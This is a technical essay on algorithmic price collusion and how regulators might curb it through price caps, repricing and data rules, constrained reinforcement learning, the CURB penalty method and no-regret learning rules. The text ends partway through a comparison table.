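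When one seller cuts its price, the other's reply can be hard to interpret. If a rival charges 1.66, the most profitable one-period reply for a seller with a cost of 1 is about 1.55. This is a sharp drop from 1.925, even though the seller is not punishing the rival, and a grim trigger strategy, which does punish the cut, goes only a little lower, to 1.473. It is more suspicious if both sellers later return to 1.925 when each could earn more that day by undercutting. But a ban on raising prices after a price war would also stop honest sellers from raising theirs when a temporary glut ends.

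A price cap is a rule about one action, so the simplest monitor can enforce it without any of these questions of interpretation. A cap of 1.473 would give customers in the colluding market the full benefit of competition. In the honest market it would be below cost, so sellers would lose money on every unit or leave the market. A cap of 1.70 would let the honest sellers stay in business on less than half their usual margin, but the colluders would keep 71 percent of their extra profit.

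A formula that follows costs can reduce this problem. On December 2, 2026, the German government settled the details of a cap on petrol and diesel prices (The News International, *Germany finalises fuel price cap taking effect in January 2027*, 2026). It sets nationwide maximum prices by formula and limits stations' profit margins. The scheme responds to the rise in fuel prices since the Iran war, not to a finding of collusion, and will run for three months at first. Fuel is an unusually easy case because a few standard products account for most sales, whereas an online shop with a million different items would need a reliable cost estimate for each.

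### Rules of the road

Restrictions on single actions can secure a collective result in some settings. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) consider robots that share a building. If every robot keeps to the right, none will collide head-on, and no robot has to negotiate or know where the others are going. They define a social law as a list of actions, each with the conditions under which no agent may take it. They call a law useful if each agent can still get from any of its important states to any other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

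A law can be safe but wasteful. In one design, all robots on a square grid follow a single winding route through every point. They never collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100 a robot may pass thousands of points to reach a neighbouring one. A better design lays one-way lanes over the grid and sets priority rules at junctions. On a large grid with few robots for its size, the detour is then about twice the length of one side.

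Shoham and Tennenholtz also prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general. A designer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The choices depend on each other, because forbidding one action may make another safe. The problem becomes manageable under certain restrictions, for instance if agents consist of nearly independent parts and few laws affect each part. The designer also has to solve it only once, before the agents start. When several useful laws exist, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, suggest choosing one that is simple or restricts agents as little as possible.

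A collision between robots is a visible event that a law can forbid directly, but two sellers who both charge 1.925 may or may not be colluding. Robots also gain nothing from a collision, so they have little reason to look for a way around the law, whereas sellers can profit from colluding. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that the theory assumes that agents obey the law, although obeying may be irrational for agents built by different designers.

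### Limits on repricing

For prices, the closest equivalent to a traffic rule is a limit on when sellers may change them. Such a limit can be justified even when sellers aren't colluding. Suppose one seller reprices every hour and its rival once a week. The slow seller knows that the fast one can undercut any price it posts, so it gains little by cutting. Both can end up charging more than the competitive price without any threat. If both must set prices once a day at the same moment, the fast seller loses this advantage, and an inspector can enforce the rule just by checking when prices change. But sellers can no longer respond to a sudden shortage during the day.

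Making price changes less frequent does little by itself to prevent collusion sustained by threats. If sellers discount profits by 5 percent a year, a regulator would have to freeze prices for about 18 years at a time to bring the discount factor between price changes below 0.39, the threshold for a grim trigger strategy to sustain collusion.

Setting prices simultaneously may even help programs to collude. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) let two Q-learners reprice at random times in a logit market and varied the chance that both did so at once. Programs without memory reached high prices only when they often repriced together. The same was true of programs that knew a rival's average price since their own last change. Programs that could see the rival's current price colluded whether or not they repriced together. Conjeaud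 and colleagues conclude that random delays, nearly the opposite of a common daily deadline, would reduce the risk of collusion.

Evidence on petrol price rules is mixed. Western Australia has required stations to set prices once a day since 2001, and Conjeaud and colleagues read the research as pointing to higher prices and tacit collusion there. Another study found no significant change in Western Australia, but lower prices in Austria, where stations may raise prices only once a day but cut them at any time. According to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, the German government's first evaluation of its noon rule found that fuel had probably not become cheaper, although prices were steadier over the day. dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) reports that opposition to the rule was growing by September 2026.

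### Limits on data

A regulator could instead forbid pricing programs to use rivals' prices. Sellers could still reprice whenever they liked, but their programs could no longer automatically undercut or punish a rival in response to its posted price. Enforcement would be harder, since someone would have to inspect each program's inputs. The rule would also stop an honest seller's program from matching a discount.

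A seller that sees no price but its own can still infer from its sales that something has happened, and respond. In the logit market, if a seller charges 1.925 and its rival drops to 1.66, the seller's share of customers falls from 36.5 to 21.7 percent. Random changes in demand would make this inference less reliable, so the ban should weaken threats more in markets where demand fluctuates more.

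Ignoring rivals also makes learning harder. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, studied sellers that estimate demand from experience and charge the price that looks most profitable, with small random experiments. In their example, the competitive price is 1.56 and the collusive price is 2.08. When neither seller considered the other's prices, three simulations with identical settings ended differently: one near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one at neither. Larger, permanent experiments led to competitive prices but reduced the sellers' revenue. Sellers that did use rivals' prices reached the competitive outcome efficiently and earned more than those that ignored them.

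The results show that a data ban could keep prices high in a market without threats, by taking away the information that sellers need to find the competitive price. They don't show whether a ban would disrupt threats, because these sellers maximise one period's revenue and never punish.

San Francisco has gone further than restricting data. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) describes the city's rule as a ban on any use of algorithms in rental pricing, and develops a statistical audit as an alternative. Inspectors don't need to examine code to enforce the ban, but it also forbids landlords from using a program that only forecasts demand. Landlords can still read rivals' advertisements and respond to rent cuts without an algorithm.

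## Can constrained training rule the strategy out?

A designer might let firms keep their pricing algorithms but change how the algorithms learn, so that they never acquire the forbidden strategy. The standard tool is constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit. It works well for one learner whose cost depends on visible behaviour, but collusion involves at least two learners and a threat they may never carry out.

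### Reward, cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process describes the learner's problem. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, a discount factor δ, a reward r and a cost c for every combination of state and action, and a limit d on the cost. For a pricing program, the state could be last period's prices and the action its next price. The program looks for a policy π that will

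maximise V_r(π) = E[r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …]

subject to V_c(π) = E[c₀ + δc₁ + δ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over everything that can happen when the program follows π. The usual method combines the two lines into one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the charge for each unit of cost. Training adjusts it automatically:

1. Hold λ fixed and train the policy on the reward r − λc with any ordinary learning method.
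2. Run the policy and measure its cost, V_c.
3. Replace λ by λ + η(V_c − d), or by zero if that is negative, where η is a small step size. The charge rises when the policy costs too much and falls when it has room to spare.
4. Repeat.

Suppose one firm owns both products in the logit market, and its program can charge either 1.473 or 1.925 for both. A period at the high price has a cost of 1, and the limit allows an average cost of 0.5 per period. The high price earns 0.115 more per product, so the program chooses it as long as λ is below 0.115. With η = 0.02 and λ starting at 0, each round at the high price adds 0.01 to λ. After 12 rounds λ reaches 0.12 and the program switches to the low price. The cost is then zero, so λ falls to 0.11 and the program returns to the high price. It keeps switching every round and never settles on a fixed policy of choosing the high price with probability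 one half.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that most guarantees for this kind of training therefore cover only a mixture, in which the owner stores every policy from training and picks one at random. In the example, the mixture meets the limit on average, but half the time the owner deploys a program that always charges 1.925.

Lu and colleagues solve this by adding a small reward for randomness, equal to τ times the entropy of the policy. With τ = 0.02, the program in the example charges the high price 56 percent of the time at λ = 0.11 and 43 percent at λ = 0.12, so small changes in λ no longer cause large jumps in behaviour. Their method also pulls λ slightly towards zero at each update. They prove that, with these changes, the last policy can get as close as desired to the best policy that respects the limit, though halving the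 error can take about eleven times as many policy updates.

Another solution is to keep adjusting the multipliers, λ, after deployment. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. No fixed values of the multipliers produce this behaviour. The researchers make the multipliers part of the state, so the robot moves on as they change, and prove that its actual path meets the requirements in the long run. A pricing program of this type would comply by alternating between prices of 1.473 and 1.925.

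For a single learner, using the Lagrangian also leaves the best achievable reward unchanged in principle. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the smallest value L can reach, when the policy maximises it and λ minimises it, equals rather than exceeds the best reward that any permitted policy can earn. The proof requires that rewards are bounded and that at least one policy stays strictly within the limit. It describes each policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. Reward and cost are weighted sums of these shares, and for any two policies there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs. The problem is therefore linear, and in linear problems the two values are always equal.

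The result assumes that the environment follows fixed probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the equality fails because a single learner has to allow for uncertainty about how its environment works. A seller whose rival is still learning is in a harder position, because the rival is part of its environment and changes in response to what the seller does.

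### When several agents share a limit

In a constrained Markov game, each agent has its own reward, but the cost can depend on what all of them do, so what one agent may do depends on the others. Suppose a designer requires two sellers to leave customers as well off as under competition (0.715 on the earlier measure). If one seller charges 1.473, the other may also charge up to 1.473. If one charges 1.925, the other may charge no more than 1.32, well below the competitive price, to make up for its rival's higher price.

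Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, note that when some players violate the constraints, others can be left with no permitted response. They prove that an equilibrium exists when all players share the same constraints and the payoffs and constraints meet certain conditions on their shape. Their learning method converges in potential games, where a single function gives what each player gains by changing its own strategy. The logit market has no such function, so the convergence result does not cover it.

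The Lagrangian can also fail when the agents have identical interests, as a small example from Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, shows. Two agents each choose option 1 or option 2. Each earns 3 if both choose option 1, 4 if both choose option 2, and 2 if they differ. When both choose option 2 there is a cost of 1, and the average cost may not exceed 1/2. If the agents choose option 2 independently with probabilities x and y, the problem is to

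maximise 3 − x − y + 3xy

subject to xy ≤ 1/2

The agents' best independent policy is x = y = √½ ≈ 0.71, which earns each about 3.09. But the Lagrangian value has a minimum of 3.5, at a charge of λ = 1. At that charge, the agents do equally well whether both always choose option 1, which is allowed, or both always choose option 2, which breaks the limit. Because the Lagrangian value is never below 3.5, no λ leads the agents to their best independent policy.

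They could earn 3.5 within the limit if they both used the same coin toss to choose their options. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025) recalls that constrained teams generally need such joint randomisation for the Lagrangian to lose nothing. A multiplier that both agents can see could serve as the coin. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), agents with separately evolving states repeatedly exchange estimates of the multiplier with their neighbours, and violations shrink as they exchange more often. This is fine for a team of robots, but a shared signal would give competing sellers a new way to coordinate.

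A shared signal is also less useful when agents have different interests. In ordinary games, computers can efficiently find a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating from the action a shared signal assigns them. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* that when each player's permitted strategies depend on the others', finding a correlated equilibrium is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

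Alatur and colleagues avoid the Lagrangian. In each round, every agent works out the best change it could make without breaking the limit, and only the agent with the most to gain makes its change. This converges to an equilibrium in potential games, but someone has to choose which agent makes its change in each round. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) proposes turning individual constraints into penalties, so that a player with no permitted move still has a best available move.

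### Which cost would represent collusion?

Training can only enforce a limit on a quantity that the designer has defined. The simplest choice is the number of periods in which the price is above a set level. This fits the theory perfectly, but it has the weaknesses of a price cap, and a limit on the average also permits high prices on some days if they are low on others.

A cost could instead depend on history. For example, the designer could add the last two periods' prices to the state and assign a cost of 1 whenever a program lowers its price just after its rival has done so. The state can also include a running total of these costs. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a state that tracks how much of its allowance a learner has used, and discusses an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that sets the reward to minus infinity once the allowance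 is used up.

Two sellers with trigger strategies never cut their prices, so their average cost is zero and the multiplier never rises. In Paternain and colleagues' terms, the programs spend no time in the histories where they would punish, so these histories add nothing to the cost. Random exploration causes some price cuts early in training, but the measured cost of punishment fades as exploration declines.

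The designer can correct this by starting some training runs from histories in which somebody has just cut a price. At δ = 0.95, the first period of each run carries 5 percent of the total weight, so an immediate punishment would show up in the cost. Lu and colleagues count it as an advantage that they do not assume runs can start in every state, which is hard to arrange in practice. But a designer who wants to constrain a threat needs to start runs in the states where it would be carried out.

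The third possibility is to put a cost on the policy's responsiveness, meaning the difference between what a program would do after a price cut and what it would do otherwise. This comes closest to penalizing the threat itself. But the cost no longer depends on just one action in one state, so the proof that a single learner loses nothing by using the Lagrangian does not apply.

A rule about responsiveness compares several possible runs, so it is what Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains policies directly from such rules. The designer writes the rule in a logic that can refer to several runs, and the method rewards the policies according to how closely their runs satisfy it. In one test, a medical robot had to stay near a firefighting robot and avoid each burning area until the other robot had put out the fire there. *HyPOLE*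 (Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that see only part of their surroundings and act separately once trained.

Neither study was an attempt to prevent collusion. A suitable rule might require a program to charge the same later prices in any two runs that differ only in one price cut by its rival. This rule compares two runs of the same policy, but both methods normally train a separate policy for each run in a rule. They also train all agents to satisfy one common rule, whereas each seller wants more profit.

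### Simple penal codes

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) addresses collusion by penalizing responsiveness. Its method, CURB (Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection), builds on a description of threats that the economist Dilip Abreu published in 1988.

Abreu's description needs only one path of play for normal times and one punishment path for each player. With two sellers, these are Q⁰, Q¹ and Q². Both sellers follow Q⁰ until one of them departs from it. They then switch to Q¹ if seller 1 departed, or Q² if seller 2 did. If a seller departs from a punishment path, both start that seller's punishment path from the beginning. If both depart at once, they carry on as before. Such a plan is a simple penal code if it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Abreu showed that simple penal codes can sustain every outcome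 that any subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomisation can.

The plan holds together if, for each seller in every period of every path,

gain today from departing ≤ present value of staying on the path − present value of being punished

where both values count profits from tomorrow onwards. Sivachandran and Paleja call this the sustainability condition. A grim trigger is a simple penal code in which both punishment paths are permanent competition. At a price of 1.925 and δ = 0.95, a seller gains 0.074 by undercutting and loses 0.95 × 0.115 / 0.05 ≈ 2.18, about 29 times as much.

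The punishment can be far shorter. Suppose that after a cut both sellers charge 1.20 for one period, earn 0.098 each, and then return to 1.925. The cut now costs the seller 0.95 × (0.337 − 0.098) ≈ 0.228, still three times what it gains. Each seller also has an incentive to carry out the punishment. The most profitable reply to a price of 1.20 is about 1.37, which would earn 0.023 more that period but restart the punishment and cost another 0.228. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues behaved more like this than like a grim trigger, since their price wars ended after a few periods.

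### The penalty and its theorem

CURB measures a threat by comparing two probability distributions over a program's next price: one for when its rival has just cut its price, and one for when it has not. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ × the sum over all prices a of |π(a after a cut) − π(a after no cut)|

TV is 0 for a program that ignores its rival's price cuts and 1 for one that charges 1.925 until its rival cuts and 1.473 afterwards. If the program punishes only one cut in ten, TV is 0.1. TV doesn't depend on how far the price falls, so a drop to the next price on the grid also counts as 1.

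Sivachandran and Paleja prove that an effective threat cannot make this distance arbitrarily small. Let Δ* be the loss that punishment imposes on a seller, and let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest profits possible in one period. Then TV must be at least

ε* = (1 − δ)Δ* / (r_max − r_min)

If the punished seller keeps charging its old price, it cannot do better than under its best reply to the punishment, so it still loses at least Δ*. Only the rival's prices have changed, so the whole loss must come from that change. In any one period, the change can lower the seller's profit by at most the full range of profits times TV, and adding up all future periods gives the bound.

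CURB then trains each program on the reward

r − λ × TV

Like Byrd's spoofing penalty, this is not strictly a constraint, because the designer fixes λ before training.

The theorem concerns penalties above the threshold

λ* = (r_max − r_min) / (ε* − 2α)

where α is the highest error rate of the rule that decides what counts as a cut. If λ exceeds λ*, the theorem states, any simple penal code on which two programs settle is trivial, meaning that all its paths are the same and nobody punishes anybody. The proof supposes that a program does punish, and compares it with a copy that behaves after a cut as if there had been none. The copy avoids a penalty of at least λ(ε* − 2α) per period, and cannot lose more than the full range of profits. Above the threshold, the copy therefore does better, so the program that punishes cannot have been optimal.

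### How large must the penalty be?

The experiments use the same logit market as before, with profits divided by the monopoly profit. The appendix lists a unit cost of zero, but the reported prices fit a cost of 1, since at zero cost the competitive price would be about 0.50, not 1.473. On the price grid, which runs from about 1.43 to 1.97, the range of possible profits is almost exactly 1 in these units. With no errors in identifying cuts, two ways of sustaining the monopoly price have these thresholds.

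| Punishment after a cut | Loss Δ* | Minimum distance ε* | Threshold λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for ever | 6.8 | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| Competition for one period, then 1.925 again | 0.34 | 0.017 | 58 |

The largest penalty in the experiments was 0.5. The threshold is about 6 times that for the first punishment and more than 100 times that for the second. The second threshold also allows almost no error, because the formula fails once α reaches 0.9 percent. Both thresholds are conservative, since programs that always punish have a distance of 1, far above the minimum. But even with a distance of 1, λ must exceed about 1 for the argument to hold.

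A larger penalty would not repair the proof, because the proof relies on a comparison that a Q-learner does not make. Suppose a seller uses a grim trigger and its rival has just cut its price. In units of monopoly profit, charging the competitive price from now on is worth 13.2. Charging 1.925 for one more period first, while the rival competes, is worth 12.9. A penalty of λ = 3 with a distance of 1 lowers the value of both options by 3 in every future period, or 60 in total. The options are then worth −46.8 and −47.1, so the seller still prefers to punish.

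Sivachandran and Paleja observe in the proof that the penalty leaves the preferred action unchanged, but then compare the program with a copy that has a different policy throughout. A Q-learner compares actions within one row of its table and treats the penalty as fixed, not as something a change of policy would remove. By this reasoning, a pair of trigger strategies that is stable without the penalty remains stable with it, however large λ is. The proof would suit a learning method that adjusts its whole policy and accounts for how each adjustment affects the penalty, but for the Q-learners in the study, the case for CURB rests on the experiments.

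### What CURB achieved

CURB uses the last 500 periods to estimate the distance. It counts a price as a cut if it is below the median of recent prices, and it ignores reactions in which the program raises its price. Every 100 periods, it also gives each program five invented experiences, which are the "belief injection" in CURB's name. In each, the program undercuts its rivals, they keep their prices up, and the program receives the profit that the demand formula predicts.

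The main test ran two Q-learners for three million periods, with 20 runs for each setting. Without CURB, average prices ended at 1.81 and 1.82, and the profit index was 0.88. With a penalty of λ = 0.2 or 0.5, prices ended at about 1.47 and the index was below 0.003. A penalty of 0.05 made little difference, and 0.1 had a partial effect. When the programs were trained under two online-platform rules that steer buyers towards cheaper sellers, then tested without those rules, the indices were 0.07 and 0.04.

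Neither part of CURB was enough by itself. At λ = 0.2, the penalty alone reduced collusion only partially, and the invented experiences alone hardly reduced it. The researchers also forced one seller to cut its price after training. Without CURB, its rival cut its price too, and both prices recovered within a few periods. With the penalty alone, at λ = 0.5, the rival did not react. So the penalty seems to stop the rival from punishing a price cut, although the theorem does not explain why.

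The way Q-learners update their tables may explain it. When the last 500 periods contain punished price cuts, the penalty lowers the estimates for the prices the program is currently charging. Other prices in the same rows keep older, higher estimates, so the program tries them. This continues until the program stops reacting to its rival. The penalty then disappears and the estimates can settle.

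If so, CURB has to act while the programs still explore. On the schedule in these experiments, after two million periods each program made a random move only 0.03 percent of the time. About one in six 500-period windows would then contain a random move by the rival, and almost none would by the end of training. A threat that survived until then would go unpenalised because nothing would provoke it.

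CURB also worked in settings other than the basic test. With three sellers, λ = 0.2 reduced collusion partially and λ = 0.5 brought the index close to zero. In a market where firms choose quantities, λ = 0.5 brought the index to zero, while blurring each firm's view of its rivals reduced it only partially. Deep Q-networks, programs that used small neural networks instead of tables, also colluded much less at every penalty tested. Other measures of distance reduced collusion too, but less than TV did at the same λ.

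### What the penalty misses and what it harms

The theorem covers only two sellers and prices that depend on threats. Two programs that charge 1.925 whatever happens have a distance of zero and receive no penalty. The invented experiences are meant to teach such programs to undercut, but are not guaranteed to do so. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can, with positive probability, settle permanently on high prices without learning any punishment. The seller that draws prices at random in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* would also avoid the penalty, because its prices do not depend on anyone else's.

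A program could also avoid CURB's check by punishing later, because CURB as tested looks only at the period immediately after a cut. The Q-learners in these tests remember only one period, so they have little scope for delay, but a language model that reads 100 periods of prices could wait two periods before it retaliates. Checking for longer delays would help, but each added delay requires another comparison and creates another chance of mistaking a coincidence for a threat.

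Someone also has to decide what counts as a price cut. The median rule works in a simulation where costs and demand never change. In a real market, wholesale prices might fall, and one seller might pass on the saving today and its rival tomorrow. The rival would then appear to be punishing the first seller. CURB also penalises a seller for an ordinary competitive reply to a rival's discount, which could help to keep prices high.

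CURB would also penalise the fishing crews, whose threats have the same distance of 1 as the colluding sellers' threats. This could lead both crews to overfish. Sivachandran and Paleja see the definition of a cut as a useful choice for the designer, who can target only coordination that harms outsiders. That is reasonable, but the designer then has to know before training begins who would be harmed.

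Firms have little reason to use CURB voluntarily. In the two-seller test, it reduced each seller's profit by roughly 30 percent. Training on the invented experiences also teaches a program that undercutting goes unpunished, which would lose the firm money if a rival trained without CURB did retaliate. A regulator would therefore have to require every seller to use CURB and check that no firm later retrained its program without the penalty.

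## Are there learning rules that cannot collude?

CURB is meant to train threats out of programs that can learn them. A regulator could instead approve only learning rules that cannot sustain high prices. The main candidates come from online learning, a branch of computer science that studies how a program should make repeated choices without assuming anything about what its rivals will do.

### Two kinds of regret

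Online learning judges a program by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by a specified change to its past actions, with everyone else's actions held fixed. For external regret, the change is to charge one price throughout. For swap regret, also called internal regret, each price can have its own replacement, for example 1.70 wherever the program charged 1.90 and 1.50 wherever it charged 1.60. If the seller charged pₜ in period t and its rival charged rₜ, then

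external regret = the largest value, over all single prices p, of Σ [π(p, rₜ) − π(pₜ, rₜ)]

swap regret = the largest value, over all replacement rules f, of Σ [π(f(pₜ), rₜ) − π(pₜ, rₜ)]

A program has "no regret" of either kind if its average regret per period shrinks to zero in the long run, whatever the rival does. No swap regret is the stricter standard because the replacement rules it considers include charging one price throughout.

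Regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, so it leaves out the punishment that a price cut would trigger. When two sellers use trigger strategies and both charge 1.925, each could have earned 0.074 more per period against its rival's recorded prices by charging 1.66, and this external regret never shrinks. Two sellers without external regret therefore cannot settle at a constant 1.925, but they can still keep prices high by moving them up and down together.

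In a logit market with two sellers, where customers must buy from one of them, unit cost is zero and μ is 1, the competitive price is 2. Suppose both sellers charge 3 in seven periods out of eight and 21 in the eighth.

| Seller's prices | Profit when rival charges 3 | Profit when rival charges 21 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the rival's | 1.50 | 10.50 | 2.63 |
| Best single price (18.16) | 0.00 | 17.16 | 2.14 |
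| Best swap (2.56 for 3, 18.16 for 21) | 1.56 | 17.16 | 3.51 |

No single price would have earned the seller more, so it has no external regret, but its swap regret is 0.88 per period. Nisan and Zerah use this construction to prove that sellers without external regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices in such a market. If 3 is replaced with any price above 2, there is always a second price high enough to make the schedule work. Programs that do this are easy to write. Each follows the schedule as long as its rival does, and switches to a standard no-regret algorithm if the rival deviates.

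Standard algorithms don't seem to find such schedules by themselves. Nisan and Zerah ran two well-known ones, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, for a million periods in the usual two-seller market, and both reached the competitive price. They then looked for the property that accounts for this result.

### Dropping prices that nearly always do worse

In the long run, a domination-avoiding agent rarely chooses prices that would almost always have earned less than some other price. Price a is δ-dominated by price b up to period t if a would have earned at least as much as b in at most a fraction δ of those periods. An agent is domination-avoiding if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that the agent chooses δ-dominated prices in at most a fraction ε of periods in the long run, whatever its rivals do.

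In the schedule above, a price of 18.16 earns more than 21 against both of the rival's prices, so a domination-avoiding agent would soon drop 21. Once both sellers have dropped it, 2.56 earns more than 3 in almost every period, so they drop 3 as well.

The same thing happens in the usual market with a unit cost of 1. Suppose each seller can choose among five prices. The table gives a seller's profit for each combination.

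| Own price | Rival at 1.325 | Rival at 1.475 | Rival at 1.625 | Rival at 1.775 | Rival at 1.925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.325 | 0.157 | 0.201 | 0.238 | 0.264 | 0.281 |
| 1.475 | 0.161 | 0.224 | 0.284 | 0.334 | 0.369 |
| 1.625 | 0.138 | 0.205 | 0.281 | 0.353 | 0.410 |
| 1.775 | 0.104 | 0.164 | 0.240 | 0.322 | 0.396 |
| 1.925 | 0.072 | 0.119 | 0.183 | 0.260 | 0.337 |

1. Whatever the rival charges, 1.775 earns more than 1.925, 1.625 earns more than 1.775, and 1.475 earns more than 1.325. Both agents therefore all but stop charging 1.925, 1.775 and 1.325.
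2. The price 1.625 beats 1.475 only when the rival charges 1.775 or more. Suppose the rival did so for its first 10,000 periods and never again. After a million periods, 1.625 has done better in only 1 percent of them, so the agents drop it as well.
3. Only 1.475 is left, which is the closest price on the list to the competitive price of 1.473.

A finer price grid takes more rounds. Nisan and Zerah prove that if neighbouring prices are at most ε apart and the grid spans the competitive price, two domination-avoiding agents will almost always charge within 2ε of that price in the long run. This follows from a theorem that in any finite game, with any number of players, domination-avoiding agents eventually abandon every action that repeated elimination of this kind removes.

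The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* gives an upper limit for some of these algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer, but it grows with k^(3k), where k is the number of prices. For 20 prices, k^(3k) has 79 digits. The simulations took far less time, so the evidence for a reasonable speed comes from them.

### Which algorithms qualify?

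Nisan and Zerah show that several familiar families are domination-avoiding:

- Fictitious play charges the best reply to the record of the rival's past prices.
- Mean-based algorithms rarely choose a price whose average profit so far would have been clearly below the best. Multiplicative weights makes a price exponentially more likely as its past profit grows, and EXP3 is a version that needs to know only the profit the seller actually earned. Follow the perturbed leader adds a random bonus to each price's past profit and picks the highest total.
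- Multiplicative weights with a learning rate that declines over time also qualifies, although it is no longer mean-based.
- Every algorithm without swap regret qualifies.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains how to build an algorithm of the last kind. The program runs one copy of an external-regret algorithm for each price. The copy for 1.60 learns whether another price would have been better in the periods when the program charged 1.60. The program sets its probabilities so that it consults each copy exactly as often as it charges that copy's price.

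Low swap regret, the stricter standard, takes longer to guarantee. By Hartline's formulas, a program with 15 prices and a top profit of 0.412 is sure to bring its average external regret below 0.01 within about 18,000 periods. Swap regret takes about 276,000 periods, or 31 years of hourly prices. Both figures assume that the program learns after each period what every price would have earned. They are worst cases, and a program may need far fewer periods.

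An agent with memory can still be domination-avoiding. If a program runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each of a finite number of situations, such as each pair of prices last period, the program as a whole is also domination-avoiding. So the ability to remember a rival's last price does not by itself explain why the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues colluded.

Q-learners don't qualify because their estimates include future profit. Against a rival who punishes price cuts, a Q-learner can learn to forgo a cut that would raise today's profit. A domination-avoiding agent compares only today's profits. Nisan and Zerah liken such an agent to a child in the marshmallow test who always takes one marshmallow now instead of waiting for two.

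### What an agent loses without foresight

An agent that can't give up profit now for more profit later cannot collude by threat, but it also can't use legitimate strategies that require this trade-off. A new shop may want to charge less than its most profitable price for a month to attract regular customers, and a shop with ten units left may want to keep some for the weekend. Firms often use agents for this kind of planning.

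The fishing crews would do even worse. In any one period, a crew earns more by overfishing, whatever the other crew does. Holding back is therefore a dominated action, and by the theorem, two crews that avoid dominated actions will end up overfishing.

A designer might allow some planning by letting the program consider its own stock and customers while treating the rival's prices as given. For example, the program could count a unit's likely value next weekend as part of the cost of selling it today. But an inspector would then have to check how the program calculates these future values, because if one of them reflects the profit lost in a price war, the program can respond to threats again. Nisan and Zerah see clever, far-sighted agents as the main limit of their approach and leave open the problem of controlling them.

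### When only one seller uses the rule

The convergence theorem assumes that every seller uses a domination-avoiding agent. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* studies what happens when one seller commits to a no-regret program and the other looks for the most profitable way to price against it. In the simplest case, the sellers have no costs and one customer per period buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1, so competition would push the price almost to zero.

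Suppose the second seller draws its price at random, with every price between 0 and 1 equally likely, and never reacts. If the first seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2, so a no-regret program learns to charge about 1/2 and earns 1/4. The second seller makes the sale whenever it draws a price below 1/2. That happens half the time, at an average price of 1/4, so it earns 1/8. The customer pays 3/8 on average.

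The second seller can earn more by favouring high prices. Let it charge more than x with probability 1/(ex) for every x from 1/e to 1, where e is about 2.718. The probability left over at the top, 1/e, goes to a price of 1. The first seller then earns

x × 1/(ex) = 1/e

from any price x in this range, and a tiny adjustment to the probabilities is enough to make a price just below 1 its best choice. The second seller makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, which earns it

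∫ x × 1/(ex²) dx = (1/e) × ln(e) = 1/e, with x running from 1/e to 1

The customer pays on average 2/e of the monopoly price, or about 74 percent. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, computer searches for the second seller's best strategy gave the same figure.

Neither seller makes a threat, so a ban on threats would not affect this market. The second seller ignores its rival, and the first only learns what sells. The second could undercut the first and win every sale for a while, but the first would learn to lower its price too. That response is ordinary competition, yet it is enough to make undercutting unattractive. If the first seller's program has no swap regret, the pair can even be in equilibrium, with neither owner able to gain much by switching to any other program.

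### Who has to follow the rule?

This result doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because the second seller has high regret. In the first version of the example, a constant price just below 1/2 would have earned that seller almost 1/2 per period against its rival's recorded prices, instead of 1/8. In practice the rival would have lowered its own price in response, but the regret calculation holds the rival's prices fixed.

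Hartline proposes to call a seller's behaviour competitive if it has no swap regret. The first seller meets this standard, while the second violates it whether it is a shrewd leader or doesn't know any better. Nobody could distinguish these two cases from prices alone. The definition also identifies which sellers to correct, because any seller can comply whatever the others do. Two sellers who hold the price at 1.925 by threat would both violate it.

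How many sellers must comply depends on the market. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026) work this out for markets where the cheapest seller gets every customer, in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*. The table combines their results for two sellers with equal costs and the results of *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*.

| First seller | Second seller | Price |
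|---|---|---|
| No swap regret | No swap regret | Close to cost |
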